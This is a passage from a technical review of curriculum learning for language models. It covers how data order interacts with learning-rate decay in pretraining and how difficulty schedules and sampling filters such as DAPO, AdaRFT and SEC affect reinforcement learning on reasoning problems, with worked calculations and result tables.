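Meta also used annealing to judge new datasets. It lowered the learning rate of a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30 percent of the weight on the new dataset and 70 percent on the usual mixture. The report cites a similar finding by Blakeney and colleagues (2024), that annealing can reveal the value of small specialized datasets. This method takes much less compute than training a model from scratch for each dataset. But it measures how much a dataset helps when the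 model trains on it just before testing, and the same dataset could help more or less at an earlier stage.

Sorting by difficulty and sorting by quality can even produce opposite orders. Text can be hard to predict because it is sophisticated or because it is garbled, so a schedule that ends with the least predictable text may put some of the worst text where a schedule sorted by quality would put the best. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, the samples with the most varied verbs were treated as the hardest and placed last, but they included lists of keywords and verbs. The samples at the easy end included computer code and specialized vocabulary, though few readers would find these easy.

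### Sorting web text by difficulty

*Beyond Random Sampling* tests difficulty more directly, on web text that had already been cleaned. Most of its models had half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The study used six scores:

- how much a compression program can shrink the text
- how varied its vocabulary is
- a standard readability formula
- the average number of tokens per word
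- the length of the document
- its perplexity under a simple language model.

Computing a score for the whole training set cost less than two dollars.

When runs used the same text and differed only in its order, five of the six easy-to-hard orders beat random order over roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then shrank, and by the end most of the sorted runs matched random order or scored slightly above it. Sorting by vocabulary did best, with a peak score 1.8 percent above the baseline's. Sorting by perplexity gave strong early gains and then a clear drop, probably because the last documents were noisy as well as hard.

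Other schedules drew from ten difficulty groups in turn, with some variety inside each group. The best of these did somewhat better at the end. One, based on readability, gave more tokens to the harder groups and finished 1.6 percent above random order. Cycling through all ten groups from easy to hard within every billion tokens helped with only two of the six scores.

A sorted run that peaks early has not yet reached the hardest documents, so its gain could come from leaving them out. To check this, the study trained new models on the text that three of the sorted runs had used before their peaks, but in shuffled order. These models beat those trained with ordinary random sampling, which suggests that filtering explains part of the gain. They still did worse than the models trained on the same text in sorted order, which is better evidence for an effect of order than most pretraining studies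 offer.

However, average accuracy on eight tests was a weak measure of success, because several of the tests were too hard for models this small. After 10 billion tokens in random order, a model scored 19 percent on one set of science questions and 18 percent on another, where random guessing among four answers would give about 25. A change of one or two percent in the average therefore depends on only a few of the tests. Picking each run's best checkpoint by its test score also tends to exaggerate the peaks.

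All of these models trained at a constant learning rate after the start, whereas developers almost always lower it.

### How a falling learning rate weakens the last data

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, this order gave a much lower validation loss than random order. The advantage largely disappeared with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and shrank further with a cosine schedule. Sorting helped less as the decay got longer and the final learning rate got lower.

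Luo and colleagues explain this by treating the learning rate as an implicit weight on each example, and this weight is smallest when the model reaches the best examples.

A small calculation shows how this weight competes with forgetting. Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, in proportion to the learning rate. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, describe the finished model as a moving average of its past updates. In that average, the update from step i has the weight

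ηᵢ · (1 − ληᵢ₊₁) · (1 − ληᵢ₊₂) · … · (1 − ληₙ),

where η is the learning rate at each step, λ sets the strength of the shrinking and n is the last step. The first factor favours data seen at a high learning rate. The others favour late data, because every later step erases a little of what came before, and erases more when its own learning rate is high.

Suppose the training text is in five equal groups, sorted from worst to best, and treat each group as one large step. Let the peak learning rate be 3 (in thousandths) and λ be 1/6, so a step at the peak erases half of what the model has learned so far. In one schedule, the learning rate stays at 3. In the other two, it falls steadily over the last two groups, to 0 or to 1. The table gives the average learning rate for each group and, in brackets, the group's share of the total weight.

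| Group | Constant rate | Decay to zero | Decay to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (worst) | 3 (3%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
| Second | 3 (6%) | 3 (15%) | 3 (12%) |
| Third | 3 (13%) | 3 (29%) | 3 (23%) |
| Fourth | 3 (26%) | 2.25 (35%) | 2.5 (33%) |
| Fifth (best) | 3 (52%) | 0.75 (13%) | 1.5 (26%) |

In random order, every group would get 20 percent under any of these schedules, because each step would contain a fifth of each group. Sorting raises the best group's share from 20 to 52 percent at a constant learning rate, but lowers it to 13 percent when the rate falls to zero. The model uses each example once in every case, so the number of exposures doesn't explain the difference. The numbers are invented, and a real model's gradients also depend on what it has already learned, but the reversal matches the experiments.

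With decay to zero, the fourth group has more influence than the fifth, so the best place for valuable data may be some way before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) confirms this. The study measured a finished model's loss on each training batch, in the original order, to find which stage's data the model had retained best. Further runs each placed the same high-quality data in a different tenth of training. Validation loss was lowest when that data went where the finished model's loss on its training batches had been lowest. When the learning rate falls in sudden steps, that point can come well before the end. Developers can predict it from AdamW's settings without training a model first.

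Weber and colleagues traced one curriculum's early advantage to larger steps by the Adam optimizer. They also examined a method in which a teacher network learns how much weight to give each example as training proceeds. When they changed the weights so that they still rose over time but no longer depended on the data, learning still sped up just as much, so the choice of examples had contributed nothing to the speedup.

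### Keeping the late data useful

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate less. Luo and colleagues got the best results with text sorted by quality when the final learning rate was about a third of the peak, whereas random order worked best with a final rate close to zero. When each order used its best final rate, the sorted text performed better.

Giving up learning-rate decay has a drawback, because the decay also averages out noise. Bergsma and colleagues found that, in ordinary pretraining with a well-chosen peak learning rate, lowering the rate steadily to zero worked better than the common practice of stopping at a tenth of the peak. A 610-million-parameter model trained with decay to zero reached a lower loss than one trained with the common practice, using 60 percent less computation.

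Luo and colleagues' second remedy keeps the learning rate constant and instead reduces noise by averaging the parameters from the last six saved copies of the model, with more weight on later ones. The table shows average scores on eight standard tests.

| Order of text | Learning rate | Averaging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | decays near the end | no | 50.56 |
| Low to high quality | decays near the end | no | 50.34 |
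| Random | constant | yes | 49.94 |
| Low to high quality | constant | yes | 50.95 |

Sorting raised scores by a full point with averaging but lowered them slightly with decay. Compared with the strongest ordinary recipe, though, the gain was only 0.39 points. It grew to 1.20 points when most of the text was of average quality and a smaller high-quality set came in a second phase, as in mid-training. In that setting, sorting only the second phase gave no gain, while sorting within both phases worked as well as sorting all the text together. Combining averaging with a moderate decay raised the gain to over 1.6 points.

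These experiments ordered text by a quality score from a classifier that measures similarity to instruction data and to popular posts on a forum where people ask for simple explanations. High-scoring text may therefore be easier than average. The validation set was also of high quality, so a model that finished on high-quality text had just trained on material similar to the test. This may be why reversing the order made the validation loss rise during training.

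Two reports on small models have since adopted the averaging recipe. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) sorts text by quality only in the last three phases of training, because a long run of low-quality text could destabilize a model early in training. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090. Both reports sort the text within each source and keep the proportions of the sources fixed, so that a change in quality does not also change the subject matter. *WSM* also replaces learning-rate decay with averaging, and reports better results than warmup-stable-decay when high-quality data come last.

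Developers who want to keep learning-rate decay can introduce the special data before the decay starts. In over 250 runs, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* varied when mathematical text entered training and when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of comparisons, the best decay covered only the last 10 to 40 percent of the period with mathematical text. The model thus trained on most of the mathematical text at the full learning rate. The study measured loss on the mathematical text itself, so it does not show whether the model's other abilities improved.

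*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) shows the same interaction in benchmark scores. Without special data, the cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules ended at almost the same loss. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10 percent of training gave the best score of the four combinations, 38.10, with warmup-stable-decay, but slightly lowered the score with cosine. Under cosine, the learning rate was already low by then, and the report suggests that the model could no longer adapt to the curated data.

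Another remedy is to change the batch size. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analysed a linear model trained on data with cleaner and noisier labels. At a constant learning rate and batch size, it is best to use the clean data last. But clean data allow smaller batches. If their noise has a quarter of the variance of the noisier data's, a batch a quarter as large gives equally reliable gradients, so the same amount of data provides four times as many updates. Their method reduces the batch size when the high-quality data begin and raises it again at the end to suppress noise.

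Zhu and colleagues tried this on a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token, in a mid-training phase of 108 billion tokens. Average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 2.98 points higher than with cosine decay. This is the largest test of these remedies, but it compares ways of using late data and does not show that the data had to come late.

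### Larger models, longer runs and fine-tuning

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, the gains from ordering data by difficulty lasted best when the curriculum was only a warmup. A half-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then 10 billion in random order, ended 2.6 percent above a model trained in random order throughout. The lead was 3.5 percent when the random stage started from the curriculum's best checkpoint, and it was still about 3.1 points when this version was extended to 100 billion tokens. Similar warmups using the same difficulty score improved models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters by 2.1 and 2.0 percent after 30 billion and 40 billion tokens, respectively.

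Those results suggest that an early easy stage can have a lasting effect. But the larger models were trained on only about 13 to 30 tokens per parameter, while Hu and colleagues trained their 2.4-billion-parameter model on over 400. The learning rate was also constant, so it is unclear whether the lead would survive a decay. Decaying the learning rate removes much of the noise in a model's parameters, so a curriculum that had mainly reduced that noise would lose its advantage.

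*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* compares data orders in longer runs of 300 billion tokens. The text is either in random order or sorted by word frequency, verb variety, or the age at which people typically learn the words. The paper tests all four orders on models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, but only random order and verb variety on a billion-parameter model. Every run used the same samples once each, with the same training settings across orders.

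The study fitted a statistical model to measurements of the networks' weights during training, and found that the networks went through the same sequence of phases under every data order. The curricula mainly changed how long each phase lasted. Random order gave noisier gradients in the smallest models, with up to 70 million parameters. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order also caused sudden changes in the output layer late in training, a sign that a small model is running out of capacity. The curricula reduced both problems and preserved accuracy on some tests later in training. Reversing the verb-variety curriculum in a small model removed much of the accuracy gain. At 410 million parameters, the orders differed less in stability.

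This fits the theoretical result that curricula help most when a network has little spare capacity, but the changing mixture of sources is another possible explanation. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more computer code and programming questions early, medical abstracts in the middle and general web pages late.

A fixed ranking may also be a poor guide because the most useful examples can change during training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) used a reference run to record when a model learned each example. It then resumed training from checkpoints a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, each time raising one group's share of the sampling by 10 percentage points. The most useful group was the one the reference model had learned at about that stage, while examples it learned much later were no more informative than noise. The most useful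 data therefore shifted towards later-learned examples as training went on, which is the premise of curriculum learning. Favouring the right group sped up progress in these tests, but each lasted only 10,000 steps, or 2.5 percent of the full run, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

Even the end of pretraining may be too early to measure a gain from data order, since most language models are fine-tuned before use. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining. Learning-rate decay, which hides the benefit of late data, may therefore be less necessary than it appears from pretraining loss. A fair test of data order would compare the models after fine-tuning, using the best learning-rate schedule for each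 order.

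## Difficulty schedules in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, logic puzzles or programming. A program usually checks only the final answer and rewards the model if that answer is correct. As in robotics, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. With the most common training method, it also learns nothing from a problem it always solves. In 2025, researchers proposed several ways to focus training on problems the model solves only some of the time.

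### When a group of answers teaches nothing

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no learning signal (*F-GRPO*, 2026).

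If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) uses this to calculate that the model must write an average of G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) answers for each useful group, meaning one whose rewards are not all the same. The table gives both quantities for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Groups with identical rewards | Answers written per useful group |
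|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 104 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 24 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 14 |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 8.1 |

When a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, about two-thirds of groups of 8 answers are wasted because every answer is wrong. Groups of 16 reduce that share to 44 percent, but the model then generates about 29 answers on average for each useful group, instead of 24.

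The strength of the signal also depends on the success rate. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that the average size of the advantage in a large group is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is twice the square root of the learnability score. This average is 1 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.6 at 10 or 90 percent, and 0.44 at 5 or 95 percent.

### Discarding uninformative problems

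*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes two ways of choosing problems for a large reasoning model. Curriculum sampling starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones, estimating difficulty from ten answers per problem. Prioritized sampling tracks the model's success rate, p, on each problem and draws problems in proportion to 1 − p. A problem the model solves 10 percent of the time comes up nine times as often as one it solves 90 percent of the time. But this rule gives the most weight to problems the model never solves, which may teach it nothing.

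*DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling to remove problems that are too easy or too hard for the current model. The model answers each problem 16 times, and the algorithm discards the problem for that step if the answers are all correct or all wrong. It draws new problems until the batch is full. The algorithm doesn't rank problems by difficulty, but its selection shifts towards harder ones as the model improves, because problems enter when the model starts to solve them some of the time and drop out when it solves them every time.

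In DAPO, adding dynamic sampling to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. This was the last of five changes that together raised the score from 30 percent. However, the main comparison measures training by the number of model updates, which leaves out the answers that dynamic sampling discards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a run with dynamic sampling may take about five times as many sampling steps as reported learning steps. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate problems for each place in a batch and generates 16 answers to each, so it generates 192 answers for every 16 it uses.

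*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training, because each step must wait for the longest answers anyway, and reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster. The argument is reasonable for elapsed time, but generating the discarded answers still takes computation. A random-order run with the same total number of generated answers would be a better baseline.

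*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that problems of intermediate difficulty maximize a lower bound on how much the model can improve, which gives a theoretical reason to filter for them. It also reports that filtering improves efficiency and performance on mathematics. Maximizing a lower bound doesn't guarantee the largest improvement, so the proof doesn't establish that a 50 percent success rate is best.

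Other methods are designed to waste fewer answers. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025; RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) generates answers in stages and stops once one is correct. If all of them fail, it replaces one with a correct answer the model gave earlier in training, if there is one. *Prism-GRPO*, which trains models that control robots, adds a score for the quality of each attempt, so attempts with the same outcome can have different rewards.

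### Moving a target difficulty

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, avoid discarding answers by ranking the problems in advance. Their method, AdaRFT, gives each problem a difficulty from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of attempts that a separate mathematics model gets wrong. At each step, the learner trains on the 1,024 problems closest to a target difficulty T. The target then changes to

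T + 50 · tanh(2 · (R − 0.5)),

where R is the share of problems the learner has just solved. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, which prevents very large jumps. If T is 40 and the learner solves 70 percent of the batch, the target rises by 19 to 59. If it solves 30 percent, the target falls to 21. The target stays within the range of difficulties in the data.

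Shi and colleagues used PPO to train two models on sets of 10,000 competition problems for about 100 steps. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The filtered runs used only problems that the model solved more than 10 but less than 90 percent of the time before training. The fixed curriculum raised difficulty steadily, whether or not the model was learning.

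| Parameters | Training problems | AdaRFT | Random order | Filtered | Fixed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | mostly hard | 40.5 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| 1.5 billion | evenly spread | 41.1 | 37.2 | 37.9 | 37.3 |
| 1.5 billion | mostly easy | 39.2 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | mostly hard | 46.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| 7 billion | evenly spread | 46.9 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 44.3 |
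| 7 billion | mostly easy | 45.9 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

AdaRFT did best in every row, but each figure comes from a single run. On evenly spread data, the larger model averaged 2.2 points higher with AdaRFT than with random order, and 2.1 of those points came from a 12.5-point gain on AMC 23, a test with only 40 problems.

Models also learned faster with AdaRFT. Training in random order took 27 to 72 percent more steps to match the accuracy AdaRFT reached partway through training. But these figures leave out the work of scoring the problems for difficulty. The scoring model generated 128 answers to each of 10,000 problems, or 1.28 million in total, while the learner generated about 102,000 during training. For a single run, scoring therefore required over 12 times as many answers as training.

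Shi and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes and point out that many runs can share the same scores. They also found that 40 attempts per problem preserve much of the difficulty ranking, though that would still require generating about four times as many answers as training does. When they asked GPT-4o to rate the problems instead, AdaRFT still beat random order, but by less.

### A bandit that chooses the level

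Chen and colleagues' method, the Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), needs no extra answers. It sorts problems into levels of difficulty and uses a bandit algorithm, as Graves and colleagues did, to choose among them. After each step, the score of each level c that was in the batch changes to

Q_new(c) = α · r(c) + (1 − α) · Q_old(c),

where r(c) is the average size of the advantages on that level's problems and α sets how quickly old results fade. With α = 0.5, a level whose score was 0.4 and whose latest average is 0.8 moves to 0.6. The algorithm then draws levels with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where a lower τ concentrates training on the highest-scoring levels. Suppose the model solves 90, 50 and 5 percent of the problems on three levels, and their scores have settled at 0.6, 1.0 and 0.44. With τ = 0.2, the levels get 11, 84 and 5 percent of the draws.

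GRPO already calculates the advantages, so this scoring adds almost no computation. The difficulty levels must be supplied, for example from the labels in the MATH dataset or the size of a puzzle. *Ladders of Thought* uses the same update but rewards a level when validation accuracy rises above its recent average. That measures progress more directly but requires repeated testing during training.

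Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the three easiest levels of three puzzles and tested them on a harder level. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it works out which properties belong to which house, and in ARC-1D, it finds the rule behind some strings of numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent on the harder level, and on AIME 2024 for models trained on all five levels of MATH.

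| Test | 3B, random | 3B, easy to hard | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, easy to hard | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 |

SEC helped the smaller model on all three puzzles, but helped the larger one only on Zebra. The AIME gains are small in absolute terms, since 2.5 points on a 30-problem test is less than one problem. Chen and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint, which tends to exaggerate accuracy.

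In practice, SEC moved from easier problems to harder ones, and it chose harder problems for the larger model. Hard-to-easy order did badly on Countdown, so direction seems to matter there, even though strict easy-to-hard order was also far worse than random order.

### Fading out the easy problems

The E2H Reasoner, introduced in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025), sets the schedule in advance but keeps the difficulty levels mixed. It places four levels, from trivial to hard, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. At step t of T, the centre of the curriculum is at x = 3 · (t/T)^β, and each level is sampled in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from x. A small β moves quickly past the easy levels, and a small σ keeps training close to one level at a time. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the centre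 reaches 1.5 after a quarter of training. The two middle levels then get about 49 percent of the draws each, and trivial and hard problems get about 1 percent each.

A second version uses a cosine curve to shift weight gradually from the trivial level to the hard one and has no settings to tune. The table compares both versions with other schedules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The "harder" columns show accuracy on a set that these runs did not train on and that is more difficult than the hard level.

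| Schedule | Blocksworld, hard | Blocksworld, harder | Countdown, hard | Countdown, harder | MATH, hard | MATH, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 21.1 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 46.3 | 25.7 |
| One level at a time | 5.8 | 0.7 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 25.6 |
| SEC | 13.8 | 2.1 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 48.6 | 26.1 |
| E2H, cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| E2H, Gaussian (best of three) | 32.9 | 7.3 | 41.0 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 27.6 |

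The Gaussian version looks best in the results of Parashar and colleagues, who report the best of its three settings for each task. Random order had no settings to choose from. The best setting for Blocksworld scored 7.3 percent on the harder Countdown problems, below random order. The best setting for Countdown scored 10.5 percent on hard Blocksworld problems, half the score of random order. A team would therefore have to find the right setting for each task, and the comparison doesn't count the extra runs. On MATH, all three settings beat random order, by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

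SEC's results here also weaken the case for using it. It did worse than random order on Blocksworld and no better on Countdown, where Chen and colleagues had found a clear gain with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hard task. The proof assumes that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage, with m above 1. In their three-stage example, the curriculum needs fewer samples in total if m is at least about 1.8. The theorem gives the value m must reach to offset the samples used in earlier stages, but doesn't show that m is that large for real tasks.

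Adding dynamic sampling to the Gaussian schedule raised the score on the harder Countdown problems from 19.2 to 30.1 percent. The combination also produced fewer batches with no signal than dynamic sampling alone, perhaps because the filter received more suitable problems from the schedule.

### Problems the model never solves

A model that always fails a problem gets no reward from it, however the problems are sampled. One remedy is to add easier problems of the same kind. Before training, Parashar and colleagues' model solved 4 percent of the trivial Blocksworld problems and none of the others. Training only on hard problems left it at zero on every level. Adding medium problems, and then easy ones as well, still left it at zero on hard problems. When they also added trivial problems, with all the levels in random order, it solved 21 percent of the hard ones. The model needed the trivial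 problems in this experiment, but it did not need to see them first.

Another remedy is to give the model part of the solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It then solves the whole problem 0.6 percent of the time, and 95 percent of its groups of eight give no signal. If the prompt already contains the first eight steps, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time, and only 3 percent of groups give no signal. A trainer can then remove the given steps one by one, starting with the last, as in the reverse curriculum from robotics. Chen and colleagues' R3 method works this way.

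The approach needs a correct worked solution for every problem and a way to check the final answer. Intermediate states are easier to set up for a language model than for a robot, because the trainer only has to add text to the prompt. But the given steps may follow a method the model would never have chosen, so a model that can finish a solution from the middle may still not learn to find the beginning.

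A trainer who doesn't have a full solution can still put a hint in the prompt, such as a short outline of the solution or the name of a useful theorem, and remove it later in training. The final answer must still be checkable.

When suitable problems are scarce, a model can write new ones. Chen and colleagues describe WebRL, which trains an agent to use websites while another language model writes new tasks based on the agent's earlier failures. New tasks come without known answers, so this approach needs a checker that can judge answers to any task, such as a program that runs code. Majority voting among the model's own answers can replace a checker, but it rewards the model for a mistake that most of its answers share. The model that writes the problems must also be discouraged from writing impossible ones, the same difficulty that led Dennis and colleagues to reward regret.

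### Hard problems under a fixed budget

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* argues for choosing hard problems from the start. It considers a team that can prepare only a tenth of its available problems for training. The untrained model attempted each problem five or ten times to gauge its difficulty. Separate runs then trained the model on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty or a random tenth. Every run used the same number of problems, answers and updates. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained model on GSM8K and on a task of tracking seven objects as people swap them.

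| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Object tracking | Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

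Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the best results in every row, and the zero-gradient calculation helps explain why. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest GSM8K problems, 34 percent of training steps had a mixture of right and wrong answers, compared with 4 percent when it trained on the easiest. Across models and selections, this share accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in gains.

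The margin over random selection is much smaller than the headline margin over easy problems. It was 1 to 5 points on GSM8K, and also 1 point for Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weaker and gained at least 36 points whichever problems were selected.

Some of the larger gains may not reflect better reasoning. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points on GSM8K, so it started at 61 percent accuracy or lower on school word problems, surprisingly low for a model of that size. Part of what it learned may have been how to present its answers. The object-tracking results come from very little data, since a tenth of the 125 training problems is only 12.

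The study also tested Qwen3-4B on a much harder set of 15 problems from AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each. Training on hard problems raised the number solved at least once from five to six (33 to 40 percent). This difference is too small to support the study's claim that hard training generalizes better to harder problems.

The selections in this study also stayed fixed for 1,000 steps. The model soon stopped learning from the easy problems, and a curriculum would have switched to harder ones by then. The results are good evidence against training only on easy problems, but they provide little evidence about using them briefly at the start.

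### Tests with no reliable advantage for easy-to-hard order

Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard order in models from 0.6 billion to 9 billion parameters. Hard-to-easy order and schedules that varied the range of difficulties did no better. They used arithmetic word problems and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth.

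The table shows percent accuracy on word problems with at least 11 inference steps, after GRPO training on problems with only 1 to 5 steps.

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved two of the models on problems more than twice as long as any they had trained on, but the order of the training problems made almost no difference. The models' answers were also nearly the same length under every schedule, which Mordig and colleagues suggest is because order didn't change how much the models reasoned.

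Jia and colleagues found that order could change the outcome of mathematical post-training (training after pretraining) even with the same data and budget. But which order worked better depended on the model, the task and the difficulty score, so a developer couldn't know in advance which to choose.

The studies that propose adaptive methods found similar results when they included a fixed curriculum as a baseline. Fixed easy-to-hard order beat random order in two of six comparisons in Shi and colleagues' tests, and in two of six in Chen and colleagues' tests on the harder puzzles.

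### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because studies use "hard" to mean different things. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, the hardest tenth of GSM8K still gave Qwen3-4B mixed results in a third of its training steps. Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems that their scoring model had solved at most three times in 128 attempts. The trained model earned almost no reward for most of training and made little progress. These findings are compatible because a problem that helps one model learn can be too hard for another to learn from.

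The starting success rate doesn't explain everything. Parashar and colleagues' model solved 18 percent of the hard MATH problems before training, enough to produce many groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. Training only on those problems raised its accuracy on them to 38 percent, but training on all four levels raised it to 46 percent. The full set also contained more problems, whereas *Hard Examples Are All You Need* compared sets of equal size. A small model may also need practice in skills that a 14-billion-parameter model already has.

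The random-order baseline matters just as much, because a random mixture always contains some problems that the model can solve, so the model can start learning without a schedule. The smallest Llama model that Mordig and colleagues tested already solved 95 percent of one-step word problems and 39 percent of five-step ones, so from the start it had plenty of groups of sampled answers that included both correct and incorrect ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' analysis of data that rise smoothly in difficulty.

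Training on one difficulty level at a time can do worse than mixing levels because the model stops practicing each level when it moves to the next. On Blocksworld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with 46 percent on trivial problems, compared with 98 percent after training in random order. Zaremba and Sutskever had seen a similar advantage from mixing levels in 2014. A fixed schedule can also raise the difficulty at the wrong pace. In Shi and colleagues' runs, the scheduled problems were too easy early in training and too hard later.

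Adaptive methods avoid some of these faults, and their gains tend to be largest where random sampling wastes the most answers. AdaRFT gained less when the training set was mostly easy, and SEC gained less with the larger model. If the main benefit is wasting fewer answers, a random-order run that generates more answers should catch up. A fair test would give adaptive and random-order runs the same total number of tokens, including those used for scoring and discarded answers, and continue until both stop improving.

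## Curricula compared with training on easy problems alone

Reinforcement-learning curricula for reasoning rely on a program that can check answers to the hard problems. Many problems that people want solved have no such program and no answer key, so a trainer can supervise the model only on easier problems and hope that the skill carries over. We can't infer from the success of curricula whether this easy-only training works.

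### What supervision the hard problems receive

| Regime | What the model learns from on hard problems | What the trainer needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary curriculum | Correct labels | Correct answers at every level | The order adds nothing |
| Curriculum with a checker | A reward when a program accepts the answer | A reliable checker | The model never succeeds, so it gets no reward |
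| Self-labelled curriculum | Its own answers, after filtering | Correct answers to easy problems, and a filter | Mistakes build up from round to round |
| Easy-only training | Nothing | Correct answers or rewards for easy problems | The skill does not carry over |

Training on easy problems alone matters most where people can't reliably judge hard answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out that physicists who have doctorates or are studying for them can get as many as 40 percent of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. Labels from such experts would be expensive and often wrong. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of giving a system a good training signal when it is hard to tell whether its outputs are correct.

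A successful curriculum is not evidence that easy-only training would solve this problem, because in the first two regimes the model ends its training with feedback on hard problems, and that feedback may account for all of its skill on them. When easy-first order fails to beat random order, the result doesn't count against easy-only training either, because both models have usually had the same feedback on hard problems.

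### How much of the gap easy data recovers

Hase and colleagues compared models that learned from easy examples, from hard examples or from none, and tested them all on hard questions. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on the hard test. If the untrained model scores 40 percent, the one given hard examples 50 and the one given easy examples 48, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80 percent. The measure is a share, so a high value can describe a gain of 2 points or 20.

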